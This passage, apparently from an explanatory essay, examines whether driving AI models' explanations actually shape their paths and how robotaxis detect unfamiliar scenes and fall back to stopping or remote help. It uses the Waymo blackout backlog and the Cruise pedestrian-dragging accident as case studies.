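The comparison somewhat favours the words, because the researchers had tuned the controller on expert driving from the same dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, had to write its path as coordinates, which it had probably had little training to do. Its words did better than its path in 85% of the cases where the two disagreed. One could isolate the value of the words by reducing the model's own path to the same four commands and running those through the controller too.

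Commands this coarse also lose information. The expert drivers' own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when put through the controller. "Accelerate, then brake" could describe rolling forward at the two-officer junction, but it doesn't specify where to stop. This helps explain why both Alpamayo models, which had the best paths, did worse when they followed their words.

### Rewriting the explanation

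Researchers can remove a model's explanation to test whether the model needs it, or change the explanation's meaning to test whether the model follows it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the explanations of four driving models without changing the images. For example, they replaced "stop for the pedestrian" with a statement that the way was clear, or inserted a decision from another scene.

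Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If $D$ is the distance between two paths and $a$ is the original path, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a).$$

If reversing the decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and rewording it moved the path by 0.3, only 0.2 metres would count as a response to meaning. Manalu and colleagues found that, across models and benchmarks, changes of meaning moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, since a sensible change of plan could easily move the path less than a sudden loss of camera input would.

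A more basic difficulty with such edits is that a good driver should ignore text saying the road is clear when the cameras show a pedestrian. Similarly, when Wagner and colleagues raised the randomness of the Alpamayo models' reasoning until it became nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. That is reassuring for safety, but it counts against the reasoning as an explanation of why the car acted.

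In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by hiding the other information as well. Using a scene in which a car accelerated through a green light, they gave each model five explanations in turn, calling for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. With the cameras available, none of the explanations noticeably changed the path. When the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion, the explanations produced clearly different paths in a model called OpenREAD, but still didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path. On this one scene, OpenREAD could follow the explanations but gave them little weight when it had camera images, while Alpamayo 1.5 seemed unable to follow them at all.

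### Knowing causes and planning well

The main part of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can identify which things in a scene matter. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about recorded scenes from nuScenes, with help from a language model and human reviewers. They sorted things into those that affect the car now, such as a green light, those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, and those that are irrelevant, such as a parked van. Some questions are about what would change if the light turned red, and others are about how a past moment would have gone if the light had been red.

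The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in planning ordinary paths was about −0.1. If models that understood causes better also consistently planned better, the correlation would be strongly negative, because higher accuracy would come with smaller errors. With only 13 models, however, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

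Models were asked to plan for an altered version of a scene, such as one with a red light instead of a green one. Orion, another driving model, produced practically the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. Other models changed their paths far too much or produced a short, generic path whatever they were asked. WiseAD did best, making a meaningful change in the right direction in 48.7% of cases.

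Training a general model to drive can also weaken abilities it had before. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, 33.7 percentage points fewer than the general model it came from. Part of this loss may come from answers in the wrong format, since the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong and the score is below chance. OpenREAD lost only 2.3 points. Its training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, and Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's reward for agreement between words and path caused its loss. They base this on three models and did not retrain any of them to check.

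Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of loss in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*. RecogDrive, a driving model, overlooked kerbs and rocks that its parent model had recognised. Retraining all of a model's weights caused the most forgetting. Changing only a few preserved more knowledge but gave worse results on driving tasks. "Police officer" was among the rarest scene elements in the driving datasets they merged, so a car may depend on general knowledge to understand officers, and driving data would do little to refresh it.

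### Teaching models to ask "what if"

Several developers have tried to teach models causal understanding by having them write counterfactuals before they decide. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this in November on five models with between one and seven billion weights. One version of each model learned from thousands of dashcam videos to describe the scene and then choose "stop", "decelerate" or "keep". A second version also learned to write and answer a counterfactual question before choosing, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

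Most of the models became more cautious. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that wrote counterfactuals chose "stop" in 45.7% of the scenes that called for it, up from 21.7%. But it chose "keep" in 45.1% of the scenes that called for it, down from 59.3%. Half the test scenes called for "keep" and a quarter for each of the other two actions, so its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 44.6% to 43.2%. A model that always chose "keep" would have scored 50%. In a separate test on normal driving without accidents, the counterfactual version chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the other version. The shift towards caution persisted after reinforcement learning.

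Caution could still be a sign of understanding if the models were responding to real dangers. Oh and Lee tested this by hiding parts of the video just before a collision. If a model stops because a lorry is pulling out, hiding the lorry should often change its decision, while hiding a parked van or a patch of background rarely should. People showed this pattern when they took the same test. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision.

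| What the researchers hid | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| The object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| An irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| A patch of background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

The model was no more sensitive to the cause of the accident than to the background, and writing counterfactuals did not change that. Most of the other models gave similar results. InternVL2-2B was four to five percentage points more sensitive to the cause than to an irrelevant object, whether or not it wrote counterfactuals. Some of the changes in answers may be due to randomness, since a model that samples its answers can give different ones even when nothing is hidden.

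Oh and Lee conclude that the counterfactuals act as a linguistic shortcut. When they added text to videos of normal driving, harmless text made the counterfactual version of Qwen stop or slow down more often than text about hazards did. This doesn't fit the simplest version of their idea, in which words about danger trigger braking. A more likely cause is that training rewarded the right sentences without tying them to what the videos showed. Larger models might behave differently, as they did in the arithmetic experiments, and the models Oh and Lee tested were weak at the task to begin with.

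### Good judgement that goes unused, or a learned way of talking?

All these results could arise because the language part of a driving model works out what to do, but its decision doesn't reach the controls. Alternatively, the explanation the model gives could be another learned pattern, a sentence that usually goes with scenes of this kind.

The KITScenes results favour the explanation that most models have judgement they don't use, because the actions they described were better than the paths they produced. OpenREAD's response to swapped explanations also suggests that there can be a usable connection between words and path. The masking experiment favours the explanation that models follow learned patterns, at least for small models, since a decision based on a cause should change when that cause disappears. The Alpamayo models' words were usually worse than their paths, so connecting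 the words more firmly to the controls might make the cars drive worse.

Even the KITScenes result is weaker evidence of judgement than it looks, because a model can produce good driving advice by matching text to similar text. It may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of roadworks, and "slow down and steer left" is common advice when cones close the right side of a lane. A test of judgement needs a scene with no close precedent in the driving data or, as far as anyone can check, in the training text.

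The paired test proposed earlier, which shows the two-officer junction with and without an ambulance behind the car, would suit this purpose if researchers recorded the explanation as well as the path. They would also need a version with an ordinary van instead of the ambulance.

| The explanation changes for the ambulance but not for the van | The path does the same | Most likely interpretation |
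|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judgement may reach the controls |
| Yes | No | The judgement is there, but the controls do not use it |
| No | Yes | The path generator responds to the ambulance without help from the words |
| No | No | The words are a learned pattern, or the model did not recognise the ambulance |

If the explanation and the path both changed, the researchers would still have to find out whether the explanation influenced the path. They could test this by putting the useful information only in the explanation. For example, they could cover the rear camera in every run and have the text report a siren behind the car in one run but not in another. The remaining images would not contradict the report, so if the path stayed the same, conflicting camera evidence could not be the reason.

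## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back

When a self-driving car's software detects an unfamiliar scene, the car can slow down, stop or request help from a person instead of working out the right action for that scene. Engineers call such a response a fallback. It works only if the software detects most of the scenes it can't handle, doesn't flag too many that it can, and chooses a fallback that is safe where the car is.

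### Signs that a scene is new

The cheapest sign to check is the network's own confidence. A network that chooses between "stop" and "go" gives each a score, and a standard formula turns the gap $g$ between the scores into a probability for the higher one:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. A developer could make the car fall back whenever the probability is below 90%.

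This can mislead because the formula only compares the available answers with each other, and all of them may lack support in the data. The Gaussian kernel has the same fault. Far from all the data, it can put over 99.99% of the weight on an action copied from a scene nothing like the present one. Networks of ReLU units can behave similarly, since the gap between two scores usually keeps growing as inputs move away from the data. Low confidence does identify some strange inputs, because image networks often drift towards an uninformative answer. But it also flags scenes that aren't new. At an amber light where half of all drivers stop, a well-trained network should have low confidence however many recordings it was trained on.

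A more direct check is the distance to the nearest training example. The lookup-table policy that He and colleagues built for grasping a cup scores how well the current scene matches each stored one, with 1 for a perfect match. If the best score is below a threshold, the robot switches to a safe fallback. A threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven of the altered scenes they had also used to test the diffusion policy, while a threshold of 0.75 flagged only two. The policy found the right movement in the other five, so at least five of the alarms at 0.9 were unnecessary. The cup had not moved from its training position, so those scenes were out of distribution but not unprecedented. He and colleagues report that the threshold needed careful tuning. The inputs mattered too, since a version that also compared the arm's position flagged only five scenes at 0.9.

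Developers can also train several networks on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, and compare their plans. On an ordinary road, five networks might plan speeds of 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 km/h. In a strange scene they might plan 0, 5, 18, 30 and 30, because the recordings no longer determine the answer, so the starting weights influence it more. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Deep networks that learned the shortcut "stop for officers, go for bystanders" scored below chance on new combinations, so a group of them would mostly agree on the wrong action.

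Another sign of an unfamiliar situation is prediction error, the difference between what a world model predicts and what the cameras then show. A large error suggests that something is happening that the model has not learned. However, blowing leaves cause large errors even though they are harmless, and two officers who stand still and give opposite signals cause small errors even though the situation is unfamiliar. The software can also measure the error only after the unexpected event has happened.

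### False alarms and misses across a fleet

All these detectors need a threshold, and a small change to it matters a great deal for a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 cars covering over four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote staff on duty at any time.

Suppose a detector gives every mile a novelty score, and one mile in 100,000, or 40 a week, contains a scene the car can't handle. The scores of familiar miles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of unfamiliar miles follow the same distribution with a mean of 3.

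| Score that triggers an alarm | False alarms a week | Unfamiliar scenes missed, out of 40 | Total alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91,000 | 6 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 20 | 270 |
| 4 | 127 | 34 | 21 |

The lowest threshold interrupts the cars about once every four or five rides and still misses six unfamiliar scenes. The highest rarely interrupts a ride but misses most of the unfamiliar scenes. A better detector helps, but most alarms still tend to be false because unfamiliar scenes are so rare. If the unfamiliar miles scored around 6, a threshold of 4 would miss only about one scene a week, with about three false alarms for each correct one.

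On average, the 70 staff could keep up even with the lowest threshold, which produces nine alarms a minute. If each alarm takes one person two minutes, they can handle 35 a minute. The greater worry is that a reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless scenes in a row may approve the next one without looking closely.

### When novelty detection is possible at all

The difficulty is partly one of principle. A detector learns from familiar inputs only, and then has to separate them from novel ones that it has never encountered. If a fraction $\alpha$ of new inputs are novel, its error rate is

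$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{false alarm rate} + \alpha\times\text{miss rate}.$$

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends a theory that Fang and others began in 2022. It proves that under several sets of conditions, no method can learn to minimise the error in telling novel inputs from familiar ones. For example, if the two kinds of input overlap, even the best possible detector must make mistakes. Some of these conditions may not hold in practice, according to the paper.

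Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the problem of detecting novel inputs can remain unsolvable even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Any finite set of recordings is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing inputs into familiar and novel, including some in which novel inputs lie in the gaps between the recordings, which more data narrows but never closes.

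Detection becomes learnable if every novel input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept inputs that lie within $\tau$ of a training example and reject all others. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. This is essentially the robot's threshold rule, so the theory supports that rule if distance separates familiar inputs from novel ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard tests because the test data happen to have convenient properties like this one.

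For a car, the condition depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose the car represents each scene as 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the match between two scenes is the share of numbers that agree minus the share that differ. Drizzle flips ten of the numbers and lowers the match to 0.80, so a threshold of 0.9 raises an alarm, although the right action hasn't changed. A second officer's raised palm flips one number, so the match is 0.98 and the car treats the junction as familiar.

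A scene can therefore look ordinary and still differ from past cases in the feature that determines the right action. A detector that uses the planner's own representation is least able to detect this, because it can't pick up a difference that the representation leaves out. When SimLingo drove into a wall with a photograph of a road on it, a detector that compared the camera image with recorded roads might well have found a close match. Independent sensors or a separately trained representation would help, as long as they don't miss the same difference.

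### What the car can do instead

The mildest fallback is to slow down, which gives the car more time to respond and makes any collision less severe. Waymo added this for possible construction zones in June 2026. A stronger fallback is to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term overstates the requirement, since the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. An operator can also limit in advance where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, as Waymo did after one of its cars entered floodwater.

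A car can also ask a person for advice. Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers who answer specific questions from a car and don't monitor it continuously. The car may use or reject the advice. Only a US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

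Other operators give their remote staff slightly different powers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff help where a situation "would benefit from a human's judgment", such as an unusual road closure, but cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility wrote to the senator that its staff suggest routes or approve choices the car proposes outside its normal permitted behaviour. Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary by Senator Markey's office of replies from seven companies. None of the seven disclosed how often its staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' good record in unusual situations is due to the software.

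All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice conflicts with something the car can detect, such as a pedestrian in its path. But a car asks for help when it can't answer a question itself, so it will have difficulty checking the answer it gets. For example, in January 2026 a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

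### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left cars waiting in congested streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

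Waymo gave the state regulator data on 1,593 stoppages. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area without power, so some stopped more than once, and reports of 1,500 stranded cars seem to have counted stoppages rather than cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator its cars got in the way of emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The city's transport authority, SFCTA, counts at least three. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

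The fleet calculation above shows how this can happen to a company with enough staff for an average day. Suppose 400 cars ask for help within five minutes. At 35 answers a minute, staff have dealt with 175 after those five minutes, and the last car waits more than six minutes longer. Meanwhile the waiting cars block other cars, which may then ask for help too.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays much worse than the staff shortage alone would. He also notes that the cars would have had no remote help if the power cut had taken down the mobile networks. He argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, has not reached a safe fallback and arguably shouldn't count as fully driverless. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like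 an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

The cars already had a rule for dark signals and mostly applied it well. The situation was new because so many cars needed an answer from staff at the same time, which a detector in a single car doesn't measure. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This in effect raises the threshold for asking staff, which should prevent another backlog, but staff will also check fewer of the dark junctions where something else is wrong.

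### The Cruise accident

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the car chose this manoeuvre. After a collision, the software made the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it wrongly registered a side impact, for which the standard response was to pull over. Cruise later named a map error as a contributing factor, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to.

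The software chose to pull over based on a description of the scene that was already wrong. Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, since a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another one. But Koopman's timeline, which he assembled from the investigators' reports, shows that the car had tracked the pedestrian until shortly before the impact, and that one of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. About two seconds into the pull-over, a front wheel began to spin because her body was holding the car back. The software detected the mismatch between the wheels and the car's movement and stopped the car without identifying the cause. Detecting this simple kind of prediction error may have prevented a drag of up to 100 feet, but it happened only after the harm had begun.

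Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving. Koopman's other paper on the accident, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), notes that waiting for their confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover that distance in about three weeks to six months.

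The Cruise car moved when it should have waited for a person, but most of the Waymo cars that waited could have gone ahead. A general rule to wait or a general rule to move would have fixed one case and made the other worse.

### Rules for emergencies

California now regulates some of this. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules requiring operators to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits. The operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and no further cars may enter. The rules set standards for remote staff, require operators to report immobilised cars, and let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions. The DMV's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways in November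 was a restriction of this type. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

Novelty detection is unnecessary inside an emergency zone, because an official has already decided that the scene is abnormal, but the zone doesn't help before it is declared. The time limits cover how soon the operator responds, not how soon the cars leave. A company can answer the phone in 30 seconds and order its cars out within two minutes while they sit in gridlock, waiting for confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power. An order to leave can also conflict with another fallback. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) recognises that a detour may take a driverless truck outside its approved area, where it may have to stop.

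There is no equivalent federal rule yet. After NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 about interference with emergency crews, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would set similar requirements nationwide, as Mondaq (2026) describes. The bill would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how driverless cars support emergency crews.

### Does knowing when to stop take judgement?

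A sceptic can object that falling back only moves the problem to deciding when to fall back. A car has to detect that its usual responses no longer apply, and by Kant's argument no further rule can settle every such case. Stopping also has consequences that depend on the scene. It is harmless on a quiet street, but it traps the ambulance at the two-officer junction and can be fatal on a railway crossing.

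The objection is right about fixed thresholds. If $q$ is the probability that the car's normal plan is badly wrong, $M$ the harm if it is, and $S$ the harm from stopping, the car should stop when

$$qM > S.$$

Let $M$ be 100. On a quiet street, where $S$ might be 1, the car should stop if $q$ is above 1%. With an ambulance behind it and $S$ at 50, it should stop only if $q$ is above 50%. On the railway tracks, $S$ might be 1,000, and then no level of doubt justifies stopping. A detector that triggers a stop at the same novelty score everywhere does not account for these differences in $S$.

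The reply is that estimating $S$ is a much narrower task than working out what to do. An opinion article in Streetsblog in November 2026 argues that regulators can test whether a car recognises situations outside its normal playbook, takes a safe default action, and lets authorised people intervene, all without examining all of its software. The car has only a few fallbacks to choose from, and stopping does harm mainly when the car is on tracks, in the path of an emergency vehicle, in fast traffic, or on top of someone. Developers can stage each of these cases with many kinds of strange scene and check that the fallback changes when only the danger of stopping changes.

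The reply seems right for most situations. A car can fail to recognise a parade and still correctly estimate that it is safe to wait at the kerb. The reply is weakest where the estimate of $S$ depends on what the car has failed to recognise, as with the pedestrian under the Cruise car, or where every available fallback does harm. Handing over to a person helps in some of those cases. At the two-officer junction, the car is already stationary, so a remote worker has a few seconds to look at both officers and instruct the car to roll forward. The worker also needs to see the rear camera, because the ambulance behind the car is the only reason it shouldn't stay put.
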